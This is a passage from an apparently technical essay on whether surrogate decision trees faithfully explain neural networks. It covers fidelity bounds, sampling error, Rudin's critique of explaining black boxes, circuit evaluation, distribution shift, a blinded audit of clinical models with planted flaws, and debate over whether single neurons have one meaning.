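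Some findings about features apply to both the hybrid and the original network, because both get their activations from F. One is that 32 activations are enough to separate the sneakers from the bags at that node. Another is Hada and colleagues' finding that single neurons in VGG16 are more informative about classes than mixtures of neurons. But these findings concern the information that F makes available to M, and M may use only part of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in research on neural networks, lists a closely related error among the field's common failures, in which researchers show that a simple model can predict a concept from a network's activations and then report that the network uses that concept in its computation.

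### Computation and fairness

Suppose the tree and M agreed on every possible list of activations, including lists that no image produces. Claims about reliance would then transfer from the tree to M, because changing *z*₂ alone would produce another list on which the two agree. Claims about how the network computes its answer would still not transfer, because different methods can give the same answer for every input. For example, a person can work out 7 × 8 by adding seven eights or by remembering a multiplication table.

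In LeNet-5, every image goes through the same layers of M with the same weights, so shoes and clothes never take different routes. As a description of M's steps, "it separates shoes and bags from clothes first" is therefore false, however well the tree predicts M's outputs. It could be true in a looser sense, for example if M's first layer already separated the two groups and the next layer divided them further. Checking this would require examining those layers, which the tree replaces.

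Some standards of fairness concern only outcomes, such as whether a bank refuses two groups of applicants at similar rates. A surrogate can be a good guide to whether the network meets these standards if the two models agree within each group. Overall agreement is not enough. If the models agree on 95% of applicants and a minority makes up 5% of them, every disagreement could fall on the minority. Other standards concern reasons, such as whether race played a part in the decision, and claims about these depend on what the network relies on.

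*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) criticises ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a proprietary program used in American parole and bail decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin, who would like to see COMPAS replaced, replies that it appears not to be linear and may use age and criminal history without using race at all. Both are correlated with race, so a linear model that captures their effect badly can compensate by giving weight to race. Rudin's objection is that ProPublica inferred what COMPAS relies on from a model that only had to match its outputs.

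### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong" when they consist of a second, simpler model. A completely faithful surrogate would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. If both models are still needed, the surrogate must misrepresent the original somewhere. Rudin adds that a surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives a wrong explanation in 10% of cases, and that people who can't tell which cases those are can trust neither the explanation nor the original.

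This last step does not always follow, because people who have both models can often find where they disagree by running them side by side. Wood-Doughty and colleagues propose this check in direct reply to Rudin, arguing that no surrogate will be perfect and that it is sensible to measure whether one is "faithful enough" for the purpose. This answers the point about the wrong tenth, but it does not help with the two equal activations, where the explanation is always wrong even though the models always agree. Rudin considers this second problem more important, since a surrogate that predicts almost identically may use completely different features. Rudin would therefore call such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations.

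Rudin advises using an interpretable model from the start when the stakes are high. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person, but Rudin presents a list of three rules that predicts arrests equally well. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. Because these rules are the model itself, explaining its predictions with them cannot misrepresent it.

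For tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and offences, Rudin holds that simple models usually match complicated ones. Rudin concedes that pictures are harder, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Ordinary decision trees on the pixels of Fashion-MNIST have nearly twice the error of LeNet-5. For pictures, following Rudin's advice would mean designing a network to be interpretable rather than fitting a tree to an ordinary network afterwards. Rudin thinks this is possible to some degree without losing accuracy.

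### Surrogates as idealised models

Scientists learn a good deal from models they know are false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas as if its molecules did not interact. Real molecules do interact, but the law is close to correct at low pressure and high temperature, and a student who learns it understands something about gases. Philosophers call such deliberate misrepresentations idealisations.

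Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses this comparison to answer what he calls the rationalization objection, which he attributes to Rudin and others. The objection is that a surrogate computes a different function from the network and sometimes gives different answers, and that a model with both faults probably provides no significant understanding. Fleisher grants the faults but denies that they rule out understanding, since the gas law has them too. His main example is LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input. He argues that LIME's distortions serve the same purposes as scientific idealisations: they make the model simple enough to follow, flag factors that make no difference by setting them to zero, and leave out some real influences so that people can see the ones they care about.

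A sparse tree fits this description well. It is far smaller than the layers it replaces, and its zero weights mark the activations that supposedly do not matter. Fleisher's argument defeats the objection that a surrogate must be useless because it works differently from the network. But in the example of the two equal activations, the tree gives zero weight to the one activation that the network uses, which misleadingly marks it as irrelevant. This is a serious fault on Fleisher's own account of understanding, in which an explanation gives information about causal patterns, and a factor is a cause if intervening on it changes the result.

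Fleisher accepts limits of this sort. He concedes that existing methods may be poorly supported in many of their uses, because they often contradict each other and people can manipulate them. He also holds that anyone who gives a person the reasons for a decision must give the true ones, and that a useful idealisation is not enough. If a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low, but the network's decision had some other basis, the bank has not respected her right to an explanation.

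Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks what separates a successful idealisation from a deceptive one. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, let nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, the model put too much of the blame on farms, and the simplification was later removed. The gas law distorts something that hardly affects the result. The nitrogen model distorted the very thing people wanted to learn from it. (There need be no intention to mislead. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, likewise treats unintentional deception as a category of its own.)

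Sullivan turns this into rules that a surrogate could pass or fail. Write *b* for the black box and *e* for the surrogate. The map rule requires the same output for every input:

*b*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) for all *x*.

The elimination rule looks at the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. Removing any set *Y* of these from the black box's own input *X* must leave its decision unchanged:

*b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*).

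On the observed images, the tree that tests *z*₂ satisfies the map rule perfectly. It fails the elimination rule, because removing *z*₁ changes the network's prediction for every sneaker. Sullivan suggests that a surrogate may have to satisfy both rules, and judges that LIME and a popular method based on Shapley values satisfy neither reliably. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the elimination rule. The masks in the work on hybrid trees come close to applying it, since they suppress the activations to which the tree gives no weight and pass the rest through the original M.

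Even if a tree passes the elimination rule, that shows only that the remaining features are sufficient, not that the network needs them. Suppose the network answers "sneaker" if either *z*₁ or *z*₂ is at least 1.5. Removing *z*₁ now changes no decision, so the tree passes. But removing *z*₂ instead would change no decision either, so it would be wrong to call *z*₂ "entirely responsible" for the network's sneaker answers, as Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán say of small sets of neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and argues that it is widespread in neural networks, which tend to have several routes to the same output.

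### Claiming less, or testing more

One response is to give up claims about the inside of the network. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, drawing on Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism. In his view, accepting a scientific theory means believing that it fits what people can observe and committing to use it, without necessarily believing its claims about the unobservable. They require a surrogate to match the black box on every recorded observation, and its maintainers to repair it whenever a new observation contradicts it. They make no claim about the black box's true reasoning and do not guarantee that the surrogate will match the black box on inputs nobody has tried.

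This position is stricter than usual practice about agreement between tree and network, and more modest about everything else. The Fashion-MNIST tree would fail because it disagrees with its network on hundreds of training images. The position is also more modest than necessary for someone who has the network. Van Fraassen's caution applies to things nobody can observe, but a researcher can read and change any activation in LeNet-5. Müller and colleagues leave some room for this, since they let measurements from inside the black box count as observations.

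*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead recommends testing the surrogate on the questions people want it to answer. The paper treats every explanation as a surrogate for a chosen set of causal queries about the network, such as "What class does M give for this image's activations?" or "What class would M give if activation 212 were zero?" TAO fits the tree only to answers to the first query, so the tree's answers to the second are untested until someone changes the activation in the real network and checks the output. On this view, premise 3 is reasonable when researchers have compared the tree and the network on the same kind of query that the claim is about. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán's experiments on the original network can therefore support claims about reliance that similar error rates cannot.

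None of this explains the objects in the pictures. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that a model can predict a phenomenon well, and an explanation can match the model well, even if the model doesn't work the way the phenomenon does. If LeNet-5 did tell shoes from bags by a hollow in one corner, that would be a fact about LeNet-5 and this collection of pictures, not about what makes something a shoe.

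### Deploying the hybrid

The transfer argument becomes unnecessary if the hybrid replaces the network, as Frosst and Hinton proposed to do with their soft tree. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán mention this option and add that the hybrid is much faster than the network. On Fashion-MNIST, the hybrid makes about 100 more mistakes than the network on the 10,000 test images. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use, but people can measure the loss of accuracy in advance, unlike the risk of a false explanation.

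A model that will make decisions has to meet a different standard. Wood-Doughty and colleagues also consider using the surrogate itself where explanations matter more than accuracy, and note that one could then ignore its fidelity and compare its predictions with the true labels. Their network assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries, choosing from 8,922 codes, and their surrogate is a set of linear models. The surrogate ranked correct codes above incorrect ones almost as well as the network, scoring 0.967 against 0.972, where 1 is perfect. Its F1 score, which combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the model finds, was only 0.326, against the network's 0.536. Wood-Doughty and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the surrogate's outputs not being proper probabilities, so a fixed cut-off works poorly for them.

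A surrogate with high fidelity to a network is not necessarily a good replacement for it. In Eshbaugh's experiment on medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. But its R² against the true costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the data. The result supports Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán's advice to train on the true labels when accuracy is the only aim.

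Replacing the network with a tree does not help people who need an explanation of decisions the network has already made. An applicant the network refused last year learns nothing certain about that refusal from the tree that replaced it.

The hybrid also still contains F. Suppose a neuron in VGG16 responds to open water, and the tree gives it a large weight in the test that leads to "container ship". The tree shows that the decision depends on that neuron, but not that it depends on the sea. A fairness audit would have the same problem if a neuron responded to skin colour. When the hybrid is deployed, the tree correctly describes which activations decide the class, but it is as hard as before to establish what those activations stand for. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán acknowledge that a neuron's precise meaning is difficult to understand because its activation is such a complicated function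 of the pixels. They can identify the region of the image that a neuron receives, but not what it responds to there.

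## Fidelity: measuring how far tree and network agree

Premise 2 of the transfer argument is a claim about fidelity, the share of inputs on which the tree and the network agree. Similar accuracy is weak evidence for this premise. Suppose a network and a tree each misclassify 10 pictures out of 100, so both are 90% accurate. Fidelity is 100% if they give the same wrong answers on the same 10 pictures, but only 80% if their errors have no picture in common.

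### What the error rates imply

Two error rates do not determine fidelity, but they do limit it. Let *a* be the network's error rate, *b* the tree's, and *c* the share of inputs that both get wrong. The network alone is wrong on *a* − *c* of the inputs and the tree alone on *b* − *c*. The models disagree on all of these, because one gives the true label and the other doesn't. They may also disagree on some inputs that both get wrong, by choosing different wrong classes. Call that share *e*, which cannot be larger than *c*. The total rate of disagreement is then

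*d* = (*a* − *c*) + (*b* − *c*) + *e* = *a* + *b* − 2*c* + *e*.

This is largest when the models share no errors, so that *c* and *e* are both zero and *d* = *a* + *b*. It is smallest when the more accurate model's errors all recur in the other model, with the same wrong classes. Then *c* is the smaller of the two error rates, *e* is zero, and *d* is the difference between the rates. Hence

|*a* − *b*| ≤ *d* ≤ *a* + *b*.

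*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proves the upper bound in a slightly different form and gives an example that reaches it. The example has 100 points in four groups of 25, and four linear classifiers, each of which misclassifies a different group. Each classifier has an error rate of 25%, and any two disagree on 50 points.

The error rates reported for the hybrid trees give these limits:

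| Network and images | Network's error | Tree's error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST, test | 0.61% | 1.67% | 1.06% to 2.28% |
| VGG16, training | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| VGG16, test | 6.79% | 7.90% | 1.11% to 14.69% |
| LeNet-5, Fashion-MNIST, training | about 4.4% | 5.4% | about 1% to 9.8% |
| LeNet-5, Fashion-MNIST, test | about 10.7% | 11.7% | about 1% to 22.4% |

For MNIST, the limits are close together because two models that are nearly always right must nearly always agree. For VGG16, they allow about 36 to 470 disagreements on the 3,200 test images, and for Fashion-MNIST, roughly 100 to 2,240 on 10,000. A tree whose accuracy is only one percentage point lower than its network's could therefore disagree with the network on more than a fifth of the test images.

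The true figures are probably well below the upper limits, because the tree and M receive the same activations, and a picture whose activations look like those of another class will tend to mislead both. But it isn't safe to assume that the true figures are as low as the lower limits. Using the defendant records from ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, Marx and colleagues found a linear model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but made different predictions for over 17% of the people. They had searched for the model with the most conflicts, whereas a researcher trains a tree to avoid them, so the 17% is a worst case for that data and doesn't predict how often a tree will disagree with its network.

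A raw agreement rate also needs a baseline. If VGG16 and its tree made their mistakes independently, they would still agree on about 86% of the test images, because both are usually right. A classifier that always gave the true label would agree with VGG16 on 93.2% of the images, although it would repeat none of VGG16's mistakes.

### What the papers report

Neither paper on hybrid trees gives an agreement rate. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán use error rates to support their claim of approximate functional equivalence.

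Hada and colleagues come closer by printing a confusion matrix, a grid with a row for each class the network predicts and a column for each class the tree predicts. Cells on the diagonal hold the images on which the models agree. Colours show the values, from blue for 0 to yellow for 1, and the diagonal is yellow. In a short 2024 version of the paper, they conclude that the two models make the same prediction for almost all images. The grid is good evidence against the upper limit of 14.69%, since several hundred disagreements would probably be visible. But it is hard to tell 0.97 from 0.92 by eye, and across 3,200 images that difference amounts to 160 images.

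The missing figure would take very little work to produce. When TAO trains a tree on the network's outputs and counts errors, the first sum in its objective is the number of training images on which the tree and the network disagree. For the test images, one can run both models and count the disagreements.

The choice of training labels also affects what a fidelity figure means. Hada and colleagues trained on the true labels, and the tree they chose for VGG16 has a training error of 0%. It therefore gives the true label for all 16,000 training images, including the 32 or so that the network gets wrong. Agreement on the training images is high, at 99.8%, but the tree repeats none of the network's mistakes on them. The path that one of those 32 images takes through the tree can't explain why VGG16 misclassified it, because the path ends at the correct label.

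Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán trained on the network's outputs, which pushed their tree to copy the network's mistakes as well but doesn't guarantee that it did. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) finds that students that are themselves neural networks can make very different predictions from their teachers, even when they have the capacity to match them perfectly. A student with the same design as its teacher can be more accurate because it fails to match the teacher. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation, in language models, between how well a student performs and how closely it agrees with its teacher. A student's good test score is therefore poor evidence that it has copied its teacher, whichever labels it learned from.

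### Agreement on the network's mistakes

The network gets most images right, so overall agreement tells us little about agreement on the images it gets wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured agreement separately on a model's right and wrong answers. They studied circuits, small parts of a language model that researchers think produce a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, they keep it running on the real input, replace the activations everywhere else (with averages, for example), and check whether the model still gives the same answer.

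In one task, the language model GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to". The right answer is "Anna", and "Tom" counts as an error. With averages as the replacement, the circuits agreed with the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences it completed correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The model made just 225 errors on 26,000 test sentences, so a circuit can fail to reproduce most of them and still agree with the model nearly 99% of the time.

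Rarity only partly explains why circuits reproduce a model's wrong answers less often than its right ones. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a circuit in a Gemma-2 model that got 38% of the science questions used in the search wrong. One of the smaller circuits reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. Mistakes are also often close calls, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared wrong answers with equally close right answers, the gap shrank on several tasks but remained on the task with the names. The circuit for that task had left out parts of the model that help to produce its mistakes. When the researchers added back some of the omitted parts, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on new sentences, and agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

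These percentages are for circuits and do not carry over to trees, but a sparse tree could fail in the same way. TAO's penalty removes any weight that lowers the loss too little, and an activation that matters only for a few dozen of the network's mistakes lowers it very little. Hada and colleagues suggest that some activations their tree ignores may be useful only for a few specific images.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán present the hybrid as a way to understand why the network misclassifies a particular image. In their example, both the network and the tree classify a bag as a shoe. The network misclassifies about 1,070 Fashion-MNIST test images. For explaining mistakes, the fidelity that matters is the share of these images to which the tree assigns the same wrong class. The published error rates are consistent with any value from 0% to 100%.

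### Sampling error

An agreement rate measured on test images is an estimate of the rate on all images of that kind. If the models agree on a share *p* of *n* independent images, the standard error of the estimate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

and the true rate is usually within two standard errors of *p*. With 98% agreement on the 3,200 test images for VGG16, the standard error is about a quarter of a percentage point, so the true rate is probably between 97.5% and 98.5%.

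The formula breaks down when the models agree on every image. Then *p* is 1 and the standard error comes out as zero, which would suggest that they can never disagree. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate of disagreement could be without making such a result surprising. If that rate is *d*, the probability that *n* independent images show no disagreement is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *d* gives

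*d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If the tree and the network agree on all n test images, then by the rule of three we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 3/n of such images. That limit is 0.03% for 10,000 images, 1.5% for 200, and about 5% for 60.

These calculations assume that nobody used the test images to choose the tree. If researchers train trees with many values of λ and α and report the one that agrees best with the network on the test set, part of its advantage over the other trees is luck. Measuring agreement on the training images is even less reliable. On Fashion-MNIST, the tree's error more than doubles between training and test images, and its disagreement with the network may grow as well.

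The images must also be independent of each other. Ten photographs of the same shoe from slightly different angles are not ten separate tests, because a tree that agrees with the network on one will probably agree on the others.

### Agreement by class and by leaf

Disagreements may be concentrated in a small part of the data. VGG16's test set has 200 images of each class. Given the error rates, the tree and the network disagree on at least about 36 images, so their agreement is at most about 98.9%. If there were only 36 disagreements and all were on goldfish, the models would disagree on 18% of the goldfish images. Measuring agreement for each class would show this, but each estimate would be less precise than the overall rate because it would use fewer images. With 98% agreement on 200 images, the 95% interval runs from about 95% to 99%.

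A tree explains a prediction by the path to a leaf, so the most relevant measure of fidelity for an explanation is the agreement at that leaf. *ReasonX* defines this as the estimated probability that the black box gives the same prediction as the leaf. For a tree trained on the network's outputs, one can estimate it as the share of training images at the leaf to which the network gave the leaf's label. Hada and colleagues trained their trees on the true labels, so the same calculation gives the leaf's accuracy instead.

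A high overall agreement figure can hide disagreement at a small leaf. In the Fashion-MNIST tree, the smallest leaf holds 359 of the 60,000 training images. These are bags, which the tree separates from the 6,080 images at the "sneaker" leaf using 32 activations. If the network disagreed with the tree on all 359, overall agreement on the training images would fall by only 0.6 percentage points, but the claim that those 32 activations separate sneakers from bags in the network would have no support on the bag side.

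Only about 60 test images are likely to reach that leaf. If the tree and the network agreed on all of them, the true rate of disagreement could still be close to 5%. If they disagreed on three, the 95% interval for agreement would run from about 86% to 98%. More images of bags would narrow the interval, and they wouldn't need labels, because fidelity only compares the tree's predictions with the network's.

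### Unfamiliar inputs

So far, the new images have come from the same source as the old ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested what happens when new inputs come from a different source. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, simplified one component of each, and compared the simplified model with the original on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

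In Friedman and colleagues' main experiment, a transformer learned to close brackets correctly in strings such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to look back at earlier symbols, and short lists of numbers determine which symbols it attends to. The researchers simplified the network by compressing each list to as few as four numbers. On new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time. On patterns that were not in the training data, the original remained almost perfectly accurate but the simplified network often gave different answers, so anyone who had studied only the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

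Another simplification, which let the network attend only to the symbol with the highest score, led to the opposite mistake. This version matched the original well on new patterns, but on strings nested more deeply than in training it closed brackets slightly more accurately than the original did, so it overstated the original's accuracy.

Friedman and colleagues found the same kind of divergence in networks trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. The original and simplified versions agreed more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. For one part of the network that appears to do this copying, agreement on such names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, so unfamiliar inputs do not always cause a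 divergence, and one has to test for it.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that a simplified model keeps the features that are most prominent in the data used to simplify it. In the bracket task, these included whether the nesting depth was odd or even. Such features are often enough for familiar strings, but the original network also uses finer distinctions for new ones. The L1 penalty in TAO could have a similar effect, because it favours activations that help with many training images over those that help with a few.

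These experiments don't establish how far a hybrid tree and M diverge on unfamiliar pictures. They used small networks and sequence tasks, and the simplified models kept most of the original network. A hybrid tree replaces all of M, a more drastic change, but it also learns directly to match M's answers or the true labels.

Later work has found that other kinds of explanation also lose fidelity on unfamiliar data. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies methods that describe a network's activations as combinations of a fixed set of learned patterns. On unfamiliar inputs, the activations shift to other patterns and the explanation generally becomes less faithful. The paper proves that, for an explanation fitted to the patterns in familiar data, the mismatch grows at most in proportion to a measure of this shift. *Certified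 Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits found by existing methods also fail to generalise to unfamiliar data. Its own method, which removes components that are not robustly necessary, does better in both image and text networks. The loss of fidelity therefore depends partly on how one builds the explanation.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the scientific study of AI, warns that explanations can create an illusion of understanding if researchers check them only on the kind of data that produced them. It recommends controlled changes that preserve the supposed mechanism but break any competing shortcut. For the VGG16 tree, one could paste ships onto roads and fire engines onto the sea, and check whether the two models' answers change together. For Fashion-MNIST, one could gradually shift or rotate the pictures and record when the tree and the network begin to disagree. Neither paper on the hybrid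 trees reports an agreement rate for such images.

### Eshbaugh's linear surrogates

When a model's output is a number rather than a class, exact agreement is too strict a standard, and researchers usually measure fidelity with R². Eshbaugh fits the best linear surrogate *g* to a network *f* and calls the result the linearity score:

R²(*f*, *g*) = 1 − E[(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²] / Var(*f*(*x*)).

E is the average over the inputs, and Var is the variance, a measure of how spread out the network's outputs are. A score of 1 means the network behaves exactly like a linear model on these inputs. As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on the wavy function *x* sin(*x*), which no straight line fits well. The network fitted the data with an R² of 0.98, and its linearity score was −0.01, as expected.

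In the medical insurance experiment, the surrogate scored 0.92 for fidelity to the network but predicted the true costs less accurately than a linear model trained directly on them. Eshbaugh rightly concludes that a surrogate can be faithful to a network and still miss what makes the network's predictions good. This is a sound warning against treating fidelity as a sign of accuracy.

The surrogate may still explain the network well, because its task is to reproduce the network's outputs, including the wrong ones, rather than to predict the true costs. If the network had learned the true average cost for every kind of customer, the best linear imitation of the network would match the best linear model of the costs, apart from chance differences in the data. The imitation did worse, which suggests that it reproduced some of the network's errors, as a faithful imitation should.

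A better reason to doubt the surrogate as an explanation is that an R² of 0.92 is a looser fit than it sounds. The average squared gap between surrogate and network is 8% of the variance of the network's outputs, so the typical (root-mean-square) gap is about 28% of their standard deviation.

In the housing experiment, fidelity held steady among the richest tenth of homes, but the network became much less accurate there, with its typical error rising from 0.519 to 0.927. The surrogate had been clearly worse than the network on familiar homes, but it was slightly better on these. So an auditor can't infer from stable fidelity that the network is still accurate.

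Eshbaugh takes the drop in fidelity among the poorest tenth to mean that the network is very nonlinear there. The cause could also be that the network's predictions vary less within such a narrow group. R² divides the squared gap between tree and network by that variance, so the score can fall even if the gap stays the same size. Reporting the average gap alongside R² would separate the two explanations. Classification trees avoid this problem because their fidelity can be measured by an agreement rate, which does not depend on the spread of the outputs.

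### A blinded audit with planted flaws

All these measures describe how closely a surrogate matches a model, but they do not test whether a person can use an explanation to learn something true about the model. Testing that requires a model with a known fault. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, created such models from the records of 19,435 stroke patients in an international trial.

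They trained four kinds of model, including neural networks, to predict two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. This gave eight clean models. They made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy. Some copies predicted too low a risk for a particular subgroup, such as patients who met two or three chosen conditions. Others reversed the effect of an established risk factor, and others had an implausible jump in risk at some value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI. It could send patient data to each of the 32 models and see the predictions but not the models' internals, and nobody told it that some contained planted flaws. It audited every model three times, each time writing a surrogate formula and a list of problems, which a program judged by rules fixed in advance.

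The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always had the same result, so the evidence amounts to 24 independent cases, and the 95% interval for the success rate is 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed effects. An ordinary program that Liu and Yang wrote for the same task found all 24 flaws. They knew which kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it, and the auditor's instructions also named the three kinds of problem to report. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how well either the program or the auditor would find an unexpected kind of flaw.

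The auditor also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those were real but small irregularities. About 15% of the 1,089 described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. The auditor still ranked the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

The surrogates closely matched the models, with an average R² of 0.976 on patients who joined the trial later than those in the training data. They did worst on the neural networks, where R² was 0.941 and the average gap was 0.269 in log-odds, enough to change a predicted risk of 50% to about 57%.

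The discovery of the flaws should not be credited to this high fidelity. The program checked the auditor's list of problems, which the auditor could compile by querying the model directly, and did not check whether the flaws were visible in the surrogate formulas. A small average gap can also easily hide a flaw. The smallest subgroup flaw lowered the log-odds by 1 for 6% of the patients, so leaving it out would increase a surrogate's average gap by at most 0.06. The average gap over all 32 models was already 0.126.

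The surrogates were also long, with a median of 128 terms. Liu and Yang describe them as something to test rather than something a clinician could read at a glance. A simpler surrogate made by an analyst had 42 terms and reached an R² of 0.959.

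## Small trees and exact trees: what can be read and what is lost

A surrogate has to be readable as well as faithful, and the two aims conflict. A tree with a single leaf labelled "bag" is easy to read but wrong for about nine in ten Fashion-MNIST pictures. A tree that reproduces the network exactly exists, but it is usually far too large to read. The hybrid trees are a compromise, with few leaves and some outputs that differ from the network's.

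### Reading a path through the Fashion-MNIST tree

Vidal and Ferry note that there is no consensus on what makes a model interpretable, though people generally agree that trees and rules are comprehensible when they have few parameters. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) uses a more specific criterion from earlier work by Lipton, that a person should be able to work out the model's prediction from the input and the explanation in a reasonable time.

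Suppose a person tries this with a picture of a coat. At the root, they multiply 122 of the picture's 400 activations by their weights and add the products and the bias. The sign of the total sends the picture to the side of the tree that holds most of the clothes. The next node does the same with 219 activations to separate coats and shirts from pullovers, dresses, T-shirts and trousers, and the last node uses 193 to separate coats from shirts. The explanation of the prediction is therefore the signs of three sums, which have 534 weights in total.

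At five seconds per multiplication, this takes about 45 minutes. The layers that the tree replaces would take about 82 hours, so the tree is a great improvement, but it is hardly easy to follow. The node sizes that Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán report give the following totals for the main leaves:

| Leaf | Tests on the path | Non-zero weights on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle boot | 3 | 314 |
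| Bag | 4 | 380 |
| Sandal | 3 | 413 |
| Sneaker | 4 | 445 |
| Coat, shirt | 3 | 534 |
| Trousers, T-shirt | 4 | 568 |
| Pullover, dress | 4 | 604 |

Wu and colleagues measure a tree's complexity by its average path length, which is the average number of tests an input goes through. By this measure the Fashion-MNIST tree is very simple, with an average of 3.6 tests. But the measure suits axis-aligned trees, in which each test compares a single feature with a threshold. In the Fashion-MNIST tree, the tests that a training picture goes through use 491 weights in total, on average.

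A single picture is easier to follow through the CART tree on the same activations than through the hybrid's tree. The CART tree has a depth of 31, so any picture needs at most 31 comparisons, while even the sparsest node in the hybrid's tree, which separates sneakers from bags, uses 32 weights. But the hybrid's tree is much easier to survey as a whole, because it has 12 leaves and the CART tree has 2,784. Hada and colleagues argue that sparse oblique trees remain interpretable because they have far fewer nodes than axis-aligned trees and use relatively few features at each node. For Fashion-MNIST, the argument about the number of nodes is much stronger than the one about features per node.

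A weighted sum is also harder to interpret than a comparison because it can come out positive in many ways. If a node tests whether an item's height-to-width ratio is above 2, everything that passes is tall and narrow. Two sneakers can pass the test on 32 activations because of different neurons, so the test need not identify any one property that sneakers share. For a given picture, one can still sort the 32 products of weight and activation by size to see which contributed most. The signs of the weights are also informative, because a neuron with a positive weight can never lower the sum if the activations come from ReLUs.

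A different penalty can shorten the sums, as in the tree with only 220 non-zero parameters, but a reader still needs to know what the neurons in those sums respond to.

### Whether single neurons have a meaning

The 400 activations in LeNet-5 come from only 16 pattern detectors, each applied at 25 positions. Anyone who knew what the 16 detectors respond to could translate every sum in the tree into a statement about patterns in particular places. This translation would be difficult if a detector responded to several unrelated things. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes such neurons, called polysemantic, as an obstacle to interpretation. It also reports that one method for describing neurons worked well in the early layers of language models and gradually less well in later ones.

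For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, activates for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If a test in a tree gave this neuron a large weight, a reader could not tell whether the test was about cats or cars.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that neurons are much more orderly than this example suggests. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to pointed, V-shaped contours. It also activates for fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. If this is right, a tree that splits on the neuron would be testing for a shape.

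Cammarata also examined language models. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. For Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, his preliminary estimate is that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

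With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The bigger problem is deciding what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers Cammarata's definition too loose and thinks several of the examples still look polysemantic. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the essay a solid contribution but points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not comparable. They come from different models, and Cammarata had better tools the second time. A broad enough concept will also fit almost any neuron, but it explains less about any one picture. "Pointed things", for example, covers foxes, cars and pool tables.

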